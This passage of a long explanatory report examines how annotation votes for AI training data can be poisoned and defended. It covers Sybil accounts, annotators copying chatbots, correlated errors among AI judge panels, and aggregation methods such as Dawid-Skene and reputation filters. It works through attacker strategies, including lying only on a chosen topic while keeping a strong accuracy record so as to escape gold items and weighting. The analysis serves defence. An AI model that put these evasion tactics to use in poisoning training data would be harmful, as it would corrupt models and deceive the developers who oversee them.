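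Another man, who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier kept flagging his accounts as fraudulent: "they blocked my 40 accounts". If several people worked on those accounts, the accounts weren't 40 copies of a single voter, but whoever hands out the work could presumably also tell the team how to vote.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification, monitors behaviour in real time, and investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An Outlier worker in Germany told the reporters that the company had started banning far more people.

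Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a similar investigation by Business Insider, which found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting duplicate accounts for years.

The trade in accounts shows that an identity check at sign-up doesn't establish who casts the votes, and a saboteur could exploit that. But these are cases of fraud for pay, and neither investigation found anyone trying to poison a model. A saboteur also couldn't rely on the sellers, one of whom took $100 from AlgorithmWatch's reporters, asked for another $50 and never handed over an account. People who rent accounts have a reason to work well, because poor work gets accounts suspended, according to one who spoke to the reporters.

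Workers who cheat for pay can still produce wrong labels. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes workers who submit the same random answer from several accounts, which makes honest workers on the task appear to be wrong and may get their work rejected. Suppose two accounts run by one such worker sit on a panel of three with an annotator who never makes mistakes. The shared answer always wins, so the label is wrong half the time if there are two possible labels. Two spammers guessing independently would produce a wrong label only a quarter of the time, because both would have to guess wrong.

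### Finding accounts that belong together

Most research on Sybil accounts comes from computer networks. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) conclude in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that a central authority that checks each identity may be the only complete remedy. Other measures, such as making each account solve puzzles or checking where its internet traffic comes from, only increase the resources an attacker needs. Mohaisen and Kim consider location checks useless against anyone who controls hijacked computers in many places. Residential proxies now give account traders much the same advantage.

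A developer can also look for accounts whose answers are suspiciously similar. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes a system that groups similar workers, and reports that the system detected Sybil accounts accurately and cheaply in experiments. But the survey notes that attackers may recognise gold items, whose right labels the developer already knows, and answer those honestly.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) tests SybilWall, a related defence for models that many participants train together on their own devices. SybilWall builds on a method that gives less weight to participants whose contributions are too similar. Attackers with fewer Sybil accounts succeeded more often than attackers with many. This is useful because it makes extra accounts less worthwhile, but it also gives attackers a reason to use only a few.

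Similar voting is harder to spot when panels are small and drawn at random. In a pool of 1,000 accounts, two particular accounts land on the same panel of three about 0.6 times in 100,000 items, so there is usually nothing to compare. The saboteur with 40 accounts would have about 470 such meetings across all pairs, but if the attack covers only 500 items, only about two panels would contain two or more of the accounts voting falsely together. On all other items they would agree simply because both were right. Random assignment therefore limits the attacker but also leaves little evidence of collusion. A developer could give suspect accounts the same items, kept out of training, and compare their answers.

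People are fairly good at spotting fake profiles on social networks. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) showed testers real and fake profiles from Facebook and Renren, a Chinese network. For Renren, 24 experts examined 100 profiles each and 418 paid crowd workers examined ten each. The crowd workers missed more fakes than the experts did, and made more mistakes as they went on, but both groups almost never judged a real profile to be fake. This finding doesn't carry over easily to annotators, because a social profile has photos and conversations to check for inconsistencies, while an annotator account may consist of little more than a list of votes and identity papers, which can be genuine.

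### Five annotators, one chatbot

Annotators who have never met can vote the same way if they all ask the same chatbot. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying workers to OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI in their work. One contractor said colleagues did it "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

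Catching contractors who use AI isn't easy. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not use AI-detection tools because these are unreliable. Instead they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. The first two signs can expose someone who pastes in a written critique, but a click on "A is better" has no wording or punctuation, so reviewers can only check how quickly it was made.

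If three members of a panel of five copy the same chatbot, its answer wins however the other two vote, so the panel is exactly as accurate as the chatbot. Often only one or two members will copy it, which does less harm. Suppose the chatbot and unaided annotators both err 20% of the time, and 30% of the pool copies the chatbot. A panel of five then gives the wrong label on 9.5% of items, compared with 5.8% if everybody votes independently. If half the pool copies the chatbot, the error rate rises to 14%.

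On any item the chatbot gets wrong, the people who copy it have the same effect as attackers with the same share of the pool, so the 37.5% threshold for an honest error rate of 20% applies to them too. Above that threshold, larger panels make the chatbot's mistakes more likely to win the vote, and the overall error rate climbs towards the chatbot's own 20%.

Copying a good enough chatbot would improve the labels. If the chatbot errs only 5% of the time and half the pool copies it, a panel of five is wrong on 4.2% of items, which is better than independent voting by people who err 20% of the time. But the developer could then ask the chatbot directly, for much less money. Human votes are most useful on the items the chatbot gets wrong, which are also the items where copying does harm.

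### AI annotators make the same mistakes

Some developers use a panel of different models as the annotators. This helps only if the models make mistakes on different items, and recent measurements suggest that they often make them on the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two collections of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models and questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The second covered 349 models and mostly had questions with more options. In that collection, two models that both erred matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing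 the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make its votes less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found more extreme agreement in a 2026 benchmark. On questions they got wrong, models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outnumbered.

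With two labels, two wrong votes always match, so what matters is how often the models are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 of the sentence pairs on which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 human votes each, and Kohli treated the human majority as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

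effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, compared with almost 2.0 for a panel of five. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 2.6.

On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was still wrong in 9.1% of its unanimous votes, so unanimity among AI annotators is much weaker evidence than it looks. Using only one model per family didn't help, and having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

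These sentence pairs were contentious, so an AI model that disagrees with the human majority may not be wrong. But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers and each question had a fixed right choice. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. The majority was right on 92.7% of items, compared with 95.5% for the best single model and a predicted 99.5% for independent voters. A developer would need items with known answers to identify the best single model.

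Mixing model families barely reduced shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it on 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. This is consistent with the formula, because a less similar partner is no improvement if it makes more mistakes of its own.

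Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A developer could adapt this to preference data by showing each pair of answers in both orders and discarding the votes of any AI annotator that picks the first answer both times. But the check can't detect models that consistently prefer the wrong answer, and the researchers found many shared errors of that kind.

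People do better on this measure. By Kohli's estimate, ten human votes on the same sorts of items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate comes from pooled votes, so it includes the correlation that arises when many people find the same items hard, but not the correlation that arises when people copy one another or use the same chatbot. It is an open question whether panels that mix humans and AI models would regain much independence.

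### When everyone misreads the task

Suppose the instructions for the bleach question tell annotators to prefer the answer that most fully does what the user asked. The user asked for a stronger cleaner, and answer B provides a recipe. Five careful, honest people working alone might all choose B. Sending the item to another five wouldn't help, because they would read the same instructions.

Annotators with a common background can also make the same mistakes. If none of them knows that an idiom is an insult in another dialect, they will all mark a message containing it as harmless. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* cites research in which workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the resulting AI models were fair when the workers' racial mix was balanced. This is some evidence that a pool's composition affects its labels, and that adding more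 people of the same kind does not make up for a lack of diversity.

A simple model shows what this does to a majority vote. With probability *c*, the whole panel follows one common source, such as an ambiguous instruction or a shared belief, which is wrong with probability *e*. Otherwise, the members vote independently and each errs with the same probability *e*. The chance of a wrong label is

c · e + (1 − c) · (error rate of an independent panel)

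A larger panel shrinks only the second term. In this model, *c* also equals the correlation between any two annotators' errors, so a developer can estimate it from items with known answers. The table assumes an error rate of 20% and no attackers.

| Chance of a common source (*c*) | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of seven | Panel of 25 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.04% | 0% |
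| 10% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 50% | 15.2% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 10% |

When *c* is 30%, a panel of five is wrong on about 10% of items instead of 5.8%, and no panel, however large, can get below 6%. Going from five to 25 annotators costs five times as much and lowers the error rate by only 4 percentage points.

A strict quota is even less useful here. When four of five votes must match, an independent panel accepts a wrong label on 0.7% of items. With *c* at 30%, this rises to 6.5%. Shared mistakes produce unanimous votes, so they pass any quota and never trigger a re-queue.

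Shared errors can reduce the extra damage from an attack. If attackers control 10% of the pool and *c* is 30% among the honest annotators, a panel of five mislabels 15.8% of attacked items. The attack adds 5.7 percentage points, compared with 8 when honest annotators err independently, because a lone attacker has no honest error to add to when the honest members are all right together. The total error rate is still higher than the 13.8% for independent voters.

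The model is crude and seems too optimistic for AI panels. Given the average error rate (32%) and correlation (0.39) of Kohli's nine AI models, it predicts that a majority will be wrong on about 21% of items, but the real majority was wrong on 28%. It also predicts that all nine will be wrong together on 13% of items, but they were on only 5%. Shared mistakes often affected most of the panel but not all of it, and a majority vote cannot correct those either.

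### Conditions for independent votes

The developer should assign items at random, so that a small group can't concentrate its votes on the ones it wants to corrupt. Mohaisen and Kim show the risk of letting voters choose with an example from recommendation systems. Even a very popular product gets votes from only about 1% of honest users, so an attacker whose fake accounts number about 1% of the honest ones can outvote the honest users who vote on it. If the system assigned voters at random, a 1% share would win a majority on only 0.03% of panels of three. Unlimited skipping undermines random assignment, since an annotator can keep passing until a target comes up. The draw should also mix people who work at different times, or attackers who log on together will land on the same panels more often than they would by chance.

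Hiding votes prevents annotators from copying one another. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* cites experiments on the bandwagon effect, in which people follow what others appear to think. In the extreme case, everyone copies the first vote and the panel is no better than one annotator. With attackers at 10% of the pool and an honest error rate of 20%, a panel of five would then mislabel 28% of attacked items instead of 13.8%. Even when the software hides votes, annotators can still talk to one another. Cox describes Slack channels where OpenAI contractors post examples and ask one another whether the text is AI-generated. That question is reasonable, but a discussion of which label is right could sway many panels at once.

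Each vote should come from a different verified person, which is the direct defence against Sybil accounts. Mohaisen and Kim's survey supports it in principle. AlgorithmWatch's investigation suggests that verification at sign-up isn't enough, because the person whose documents passed the check may not be the one doing the work. Repeated checks during work would be harder to evade, but they intrude on honest annotators too. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

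Nobody should vote twice on an item that returns to the pool. A second vote from the same person is not independent of the first, because it repeats the same motive or misunderstanding, and it could let a lone saboteur break a tie they created. The ban has to apply to people rather than accounts, because someone with 40 accounts who has voted once can still vote with the other 39. Enforcing it therefore depends on verifying annotators' identities.

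None of these rules prevents shared mistakes. The developer can address those by recruiting from several places, trying the instructions on a small batch with known answers, and measuring how often annotators are wrong together. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items, so the test needn't be large. He advises caution when a panel has fewer effective votes than half its members, which for a panel of five means a correlation above 0.25. The test won't reveal colluders who answer the known items honestly, because their votes are wrong together only on the items they attack.

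## Weighting or removing suspect annotators

A plain majority vote treats every item separately. An annotator who got the last hundred items wrong still has one vote, the same as one who got them all right. A developer who keeps a record of each annotator's votes can give unreliable annotators less weight or remove them.

### What a voting record adds

Suppose the developer knows how accurate each annotator is, the two labels are equally common, and annotators make mistakes independently and equally often on both labels. The best rule then gives the vote of an annotator with accuracy *a* a weight of

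ln[a / (1 − a)]

and accepts the label with the larger total. An accuracy of 90% earns a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 60% earns 0.41, so one annotator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. Random guessing earns 0. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, which means that their vote counts for the other label.

A saboteur who lies about everything is therefore useful to the developer once identified. Suppose attackers control 10% of the pool and lie on every item, while honest annotators err 20% of the time. A plain majority of five is wrong on 13.8% of items. If the developer could identify the attackers and ignore their votes, breaking ties with a coin, the figure would fall to 7.8%. Reversing their votes would lower it to 3.4%, which is better than the 5.8% the developer would get with no attackers in the pool, because a reversed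 attacker vote is always right and an honest vote is right only 80% of the time.

In practice the developer has to estimate each annotator's accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues call accurate estimation of the weights a challenge, but even rough estimates can help. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated workers of mixed ability. A plain majority was right 71% of the time, and weighting each worker by how often they had agreed with past results raised this to 78%. Three methods that calculated the probability of each label did better still, by 3 to 10 percentage points.

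### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known way to estimate annotators' accuracy without any right answers comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. For forum messages that are either abusive or harmless, it works as follows:

1. Give every message its majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with those labels. Estimate how often the annotator marks abusive messages as abusive (α) and harmless messages as harmless (β), and how common abusive messages are.
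3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each message is abusive, given the votes on it.
4. Estimate α and β again, this time counting each message as partly abusive and partly harmless, in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, then accept whichever label has a probability above one half.

Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem, starting from the odds that a random message is abusive. Each "abusive" vote multiplies the odds by α / (1 − β), and each "harmless" vote multiplies them by (1 − α) / β. By Raykar and Yu's definition, a spammer's α and β add up to 1, so both factors equal 1 and the spammer's votes don't change the odds.

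An example shows how an annotator who is always wrong becomes informative. Ana, Ben and Cal each label ten messages. Ana makes one mistake, Ben makes one on a different message, and Cal gets all ten wrong.

| Messages | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the two labels are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Measured against the majority labels, Ana and Ben each score 90% and Cal scores 20%. Cal's score is too high because his votes helped create the two wrong majorities, so he is counted as correct on both.

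On message 9, Ana and Ben voted differently and have equal scores, so their votes cancel and only Cal's vote counts. His label has a 20% probability of being correct, which gives the right label 80%. The same happens on message 10. In the next round, Cal's estimated accuracy falls to 4% and the right label's probability rises to 96%. One round later, these figures are about 1% and 99%. All ten messages end up with the right label, compared with eight under a plain majority.

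The calculation works because Ana and Ben agreed on most messages, which gave the first round mostly correct labels. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that it also assumes annotators' votes are independent given the correct label. Annotators who collude or copy the same chatbot break that assumption.

The method also needs a long enough record for each annotator. If an annotator's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate of it will typically be off by about 13 percentage points with ten items and about 4 with 100, even if the developer knows the right labels. New accounts have no record, so a saboteur who is down-weighted or removed can try to start again under another name.

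### Gold items

Developers can use gold items, whose correct labels they already know, to check annotators against the truth instead of against one another. Amazon described an example for Mechanical Turk in which one worker screens 20 photos, including five gold items, for inappropriate content. If the worker labels fewer than four of the gold items correctly, the task goes to another worker.

Five gold items are a weak test. With a pass mark of four, an honest annotator who errs 20% of the time passes 74% of the time, and someone guessing between two labels passes 19% of the time. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 14, the honest annotator passes 91% of the time and the guesser 6%. The developer has to pay for the answers to gold items, which provide no new labels.

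The developer must know the right answers to gold items in advance. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Assignment Review Policies* required an answer key when the developer posted the task. An answer key is easy to write for photos of cats, but much harder when two chatbot answers differ mainly in style. Gold items must also look like ordinary ones, or attackers can answer them honestly and lie on others.

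Even unrecognisable gold items may miss a targeted attack. Suppose a saboteur lies only about dangerous household chemicals, the subject of 500 of the 100,000 items, and the gold items are a random sample of the data. After 100 gold items, there is a 61% chance that the saboteur has seen none on that topic. If one comes up, the saboteur gets it wrong and still scores 99%, far above the 80% of an ordinary honest annotator. The developer would do better to write gold items about the topics an attacker is likely to choose.

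### Reputation filters

A reputation filter removes suspect annotators before the developer combines the remaining votes. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman) proposes one that needs no gold items. It uses only items on which annotators disagree, because a unanimous vote can't be used to identify unreliable annotators.

In the simpler version, every annotator on a split item gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of votes for their label. When the vote is 4–1, the dissenter gets a penalty of 1 and each of the others gets a quarter. The filter then averages each annotator's penalties. In the example with ten messages, Cal would average 0.90 and Ana and Ben 0.55 each, so the filter would remove Cal first.

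Weighting or removing suspect annotators can only work if honest annotators usually win the vote. Jagabathula and colleagues consider attackers who give every item the same label, when both labels are equally common and each item has very many votes. They prove that a perfectly accurate annotator gets a lower penalty than an attacker only if the honest share of annotators exceeds 1 / (1 + μ), where μ is twice the average honest accuracy minus 1. If honest annotators err 20% of the time, μ is 0.6 and attackers must stay below 37.5% of the pool. Above that share, the filter would start removing the best annotators, and adding votes to a plain majority would also start to help the attackers.

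The researchers also tested a second version, which gives one penalty to each side of a disputed item and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible across annotators. An attacker who joins many disputes therefore can't avoid penalties. The table shows how often the final labels were right on five real data sets.

| Task | Majority | Majority after filter | Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene after filter |
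|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Which event came first? | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Which species of bird is it? | 75.9% | 75.9% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Is a document relevant? (first set) | 74.1% | 81.4% | 64.7% | 78.9% |
| Is a document relevant? (second set) | 64.3% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 67.3% |

The bird images are the Bluebirds set, which includes many images that most workers got wrong. Collecting more votes could not fix those labels, but Dawid-Skene corrected many of them by estimating how reliable each worker was. On the first set of documents, however, it did almost 10 points worse than a plain majority. Removing two workers more than made up the loss.

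The filtered results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers removed up to ten workers and reported the best accuracy they reached. A developer without the correct labels wouldn't know how many workers to remove to get that accuracy.

Removing annotators can also discard useful information. In a simulation where about 30% of workers were malicious, the researchers removed the 15 of 100 workers with the highest penalties. When the malicious workers were always wrong and had labelled many items, the removal made Dawid-Skene less accurate, because it had been inverting their votes. Only 59% of the removed workers were malicious in that case.

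### Attackers with good records

An attacker can avoid all of these penalties by labelling honestly most of the time. Suppose the malicious annotators know the subject well, give the right label on 98% of items and lie about the other 2%. That record gives each of them a weight of 3.89, compared with 1.39 for an honest annotator who errs 20% of the time, so one malicious vote outweighs two honest ones.

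The next table shows what happens if these attackers control 10% of the pool and the developer weights votes by each person's overall accuracy.

| Rule | Attacked items wrong, panel of three | Attacked items wrong, panel of five | Other items wrong, panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 34.7% | 30.9% | 3.5% |

With a panel of five, weighting more than doubles the error rate on attacked items, making it worse than that of a single random annotator, who would be wrong 28% of the time. Yet weighting improves the labels on all the other items, because the attackers are the best annotators there. A developer who checked overall accuracy would see an improvement and might keep the weights. Capping the weights so that no annotator counts for more than an ordinary honest one would return the error rates on attacked items to those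 of a plain majority vote.

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested such attacks against Dawid-Skene. They added simulated malicious workers to three real data sets and chose these workers' votes with an optimisation program that rewarded both overturned labels and high estimated accuracy. They compared these workers with malicious workers who voted at random or always opposed the expected label.

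The disguised attack did the most damage on a set of 2,134 photographs that workers had sorted by whether a smile was genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, it changed the labels of nearly half the photographs, while the two cruder attacks had very little effect. Two malicious workers with 250 votes each, slightly fewer than the average honest worker cast, changed more than 10% of the labels. On tweets about companies, the disguised attack changed at most about 2% of the labels, even with 27% malicious workers.

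The tweets had 20 honest votes each and the smiles about eight, which probably explains part of the difference. The number of votes can't explain all of it, because a set of product descriptions with only three votes per item held up better than the smiles. The researchers also counted changed labels rather than wrong ones, so some changes may have corrected earlier mistakes.

In these main tests, the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest vote. The researchers chose this as a worst case, which is much harder for an attacker to achieve when votes are hidden from annotators. When the attacker could see the honest votes on only 30% of items, the attack changed fewer labels than it did with full knowledge, but it still beat the cruder attacks.

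In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that an attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation method. They designed attacks against one method and tested them on eight, including plain majority voting and Dawid-Skene. Their attackers could also choose which items to label. The table shows the average share of correct labels that became wrong, for attacks designed against Dawid-Skene or a simplified version of it.

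| Task | Malicious share of accounts | Malicious share of votes | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of texts about companies | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching product descriptions | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The first column makes the attack look like less work than it was. It used only five malicious accounts, but each labelled half of all the items. Each product description had three honest votes, which five malicious votes could outnumber. Limiting the number of items per account and assigning items at random would have prevented much of this damage.

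Chen and colleagues also gave their malicious workers ten gold items. They conclude that these workers looked more able than honest ones on average, but their figures support this in only two of the four data sets. The malicious workers scored 91% on the product descriptions, compared with 79% for the honest ones, but only 75% on putting events in order, compared with 84%. Even on the event-ordering task, a filter strict enough to catch the malicious workers would have removed many honest ones too.

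### Penalties for disagreeing

Scoring annotators by their agreement with the majority requires no gold items. Mechanical Turk offered this as an automatic feature. Amazon defined a worker's agreement score as the share of questions in a task on which the worker gave the agreed answer, excluding questions with no agreed answer. A developer could set a minimum score and have the software reject any worker below it.

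In Amazon's garment example, two of the three workers each gave a minority answer to one of the three questions that had an agreed answer, so both scored 66%. A developer who set the minimum at 70% would have rejected both, leaving one worker. Rejection meant no pay and a lower approval rating, as Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain in an article for the research company CloudResearch.

A score like this can't distinguish an annotator who is wrong from one who is right when most of the others are wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 messages contain an insult in a dialect that only one annotator understands. If that annotator labels all 100 correctly and the others miss only those insults, that annotator's agreement score is 80%. A careless annotator who gets 20 easy messages wrong has the same score. A developer who required a score of at least 85% would reject the only person who understood the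 dialect.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness, because whenever they hold a majority on a panel, they gain standing and the honest member loses it. Honest annotators who fear losing pay also have a reason to guess what others will say instead of reporting what they think, and votes cast that way are not independent. Paying for every completed item and using agreement only to choose whose work to check would avoid most of the pressure to guess.

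### When weighting does worse than a plain majority

As attackers multiply, they outvote the other annotators on more items, and weighting by past agreement starts to favour them. Burke and Klein simulated a pool with 40 ordinary workers who were right 60% of the time on average, five experts who were right 85%, and up to 40 attackers who were right 15%. Weighting by past agreement did worse than a plain majority once attackers made up about 30% of the pool.

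This happens because, if everyone votes equally often, the typical vote in this pool is more likely wrong than right once attackers exceed about 27%. Above that share, the consensus is usually wrong, so agreeing with it is a sign of a bad annotator. The weights in this scheme also can't fall below zero, so it can never treat attackers' votes as evidence against the labels they chose. Two of the probability-based methods, which can do this, kept their accuracy until attackers reached about 35%, although their results then varied much more from run to run.

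Dawid-Skene can fail sooner than a plain majority vote if the attackers collude. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators and 5,000 items with three possible labels. The attackers all gave the same wrong label on half the items and the right label on the rest. As the number of attackers grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy quickly fell to 50%, as one would expect if it got every attacked item wrong and the others right. The majority vote's accuracy fell more slowly and stayed higher until attackers made up half the pool.

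When the attackers made ordinary mistakes on the other items, as honest annotators do, Dawid-Skene remained accurate until attackers made up about 20% of the pool. Beyond that, it was the least accurate of the methods tested. The first attack was apparently so effective partly because the attackers had labelled all the other items correctly.

### Guarantees against arbitrary attackers

Jagabathula and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage attackers can do, whatever their strategy. The limit applies to the filter that gives out two penalties per disputed item, when the developer also uses the penalties to choose the label. They assume that attackers collude, see every honest vote and label as many items as they like, and that honest annotators never make mistakes.

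To find the limit, the researchers assign each item to one of its honest annotators, spreading the items as evenly as possible. With *k* attackers, the number of wrong or undecided labels can't exceed the number of items assigned to the 2*k* busiest honest annotators. If there are 10,000 items, ten attackers and 90 honest annotators with equal loads, each honest annotator is assigned about 111 items, so the attackers can spoil at most about 2,220. The researchers also prove that some attack would spoil at least as many items as are assigned to *k* − 1 annotators, which is about 1,000 in this example.

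With the filter, 10% of the annotators could cause the loss of 10–22% of all items. Under the same assumptions, a plain majority could lose every item, because four attackers could outvote three honest annotators each time. The filter's limit depends on the number of attackers, not on how many votes each one casts.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) and Ma and Olshevsky (2020) developed other methods for arbitrary attackers. According to Traganitis and Giannakis, both assume that more than half the annotators are honest and that each honest annotator has one accuracy for all labels. Ma and Olshevsky's method, robust matrix completion, starts from a table of how often each pair of annotators agrees. With two labels and independent errors, annotators with accuracies *a* and *b* satisfy

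P(agree) − P(disagree) = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

One number per annotator therefore determines the whole honest part of the table. The method estimates those numbers even though some entries are missing and attackers have corrupted others. Traganitis and Giannakis tested it on six real data sets with attackers who lied on 90% of items. It beat plain majority voting and Dawid-Skene until attackers made up about half the pool. It lost accuracy against attackers who lied on half the items and imitated honest mistakes on the rest.

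Traganitis and Giannakis's own method also uses agreement between pairs of annotators, but allows different error rates for each label. It divides annotators into two groups. To identify the honest group, the developer must either assume it is the larger one or name one trusted annotator. With a trusted annotator, the method could often cope with a majority of attackers. But in simulations where attackers imitated honest mistakes, it put everyone in the same group when the attackers lied on only a small share of items. An attacker who lies only about a single topic would therefore probably escape detection.

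Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study how to combine votes on a single item when the developer has no records. If up to *k* voters may be malicious, the best estimate under one standard measure of error is the average of the votes left after removing the *k* highest and *k* lowest. With two labels, this never changes which label is ahead. For example, when *k* = 1, a 3–2 vote becomes 2–1.

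The extra error that attackers cause grows at most in proportion to γ / (1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of the panel. This factor is 0.125 when the share is 10% and 2 when it is 40%. Guo and Kong's result applies only when γ is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest votes are. For a given share of attackers, a larger panel doesn't reduce the error, because the model allows honest voters to make the same mistakes.

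### Why the developer needs trusted labels

Jagabathula and colleagues give a simple case that no voting rule can solve. One honest annotator labels every item correctly, and one liar gives the opposite label each time. If the developer knows nothing else about them, the two are interchangeable, so no rule can identify the honest one better than chance.

The same argument applies to a large group. Suppose 60% of annotators give one label to every item and 40% give the other. The 60% may be honest and the rest liars, or the 60% may be coordinated liars and the rest honest. Both cases produce the same votes, so any method that uses only the votes must return the same labels in both, and in one of them every label is wrong.

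These methods assume an honest majority and can't confirm it from the votes, even with more data. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cal, the votes fit equally well if Cal is always wrong and the other two are right 90% of the time, or if Cal is always right and the other two are right 10% of the time. Dawid-Skene settles on the first explanation only because it starts from the majority labels. The formula for pairs has the same ambiguity, since replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b* leaves the product unchanged.

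A few labels from a trusted person can show which group is lying. One is enough if the two groups disagree on everything. Guo and Kong summarise a more general result by Steinhardt and colleagues for people who rate the quality of items. Even if only a fraction of the raters are reliable, the developer can find almost all the good items by checking a number of items that doesn't grow with the number of raters.

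The trusted labels have to cover the items on which the attackers lie. If a group lies on 500 items out of 100,000, the developer would need to check about 600 random items for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking items on the threatened topic is far more efficient. The expert can also check ordinary items after the annotators have voted, so there are no gold items for them to recognise.

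Suppose panels of three are drawn from a pool of 40 annotators, and an expert checks 50 of the 500 items on household chemicals. That gives almost four checked votes per annotator. An honest annotator who errs 20% of the time would get all four wrong only 0.16% of the time, while a saboteur who attacks the topic would do so every time. With a pool of 1,000, most annotators would have no checked votes, and even checking all 500 items would yield only 1.5 votes each. The developer could instead give all the items on sensitive topics to a smaller group of annotators, but would have to make sure that attackers could not choose to join it.

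## How much leaked poison a trained model tolerates

The leak rate measures how many false labels get past a vote, not how much damage they do. If attackers who control 10% of the pool target 100,000 items, panels of three let through 2,800 false labels. A model might tolerate 2,800 random mistakes but be badly harmed by a few hundred chosen by an attacker.

### Random errors average out

Computer scientists usually study this using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives randomly drawn examples labelled by an unknown rule. It must find a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new items, but may fail with a small probability δ. Under *random classification noise*, each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the item and of errors in other labels.

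Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that a learner can tolerate any noise rate η below 1/2. According to *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, the number of examples it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − 2η), so that number stays manageable until η gets close to 1/2.

To see why, count how often a rule disagrees with the noisy labels. The right rule disagrees at rate η. A rule that errs on a share ε of items disagrees at rate

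η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε = η + ε(1 − 2η)

The right rule therefore leads by ε(1 − 2η). Noise narrows this lead but doesn't reverse it, so with enough examples a learner can find the right rule by choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Detecting a lead half as wide takes about four times as many examples, so the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.12 when 2.8% of labels are wrong, 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong.

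Real annotators don't quite fit the model, since they err more on hard items. But it explains why developers can train useful models on labels that are often wrong.

### Chosen errors set a floor

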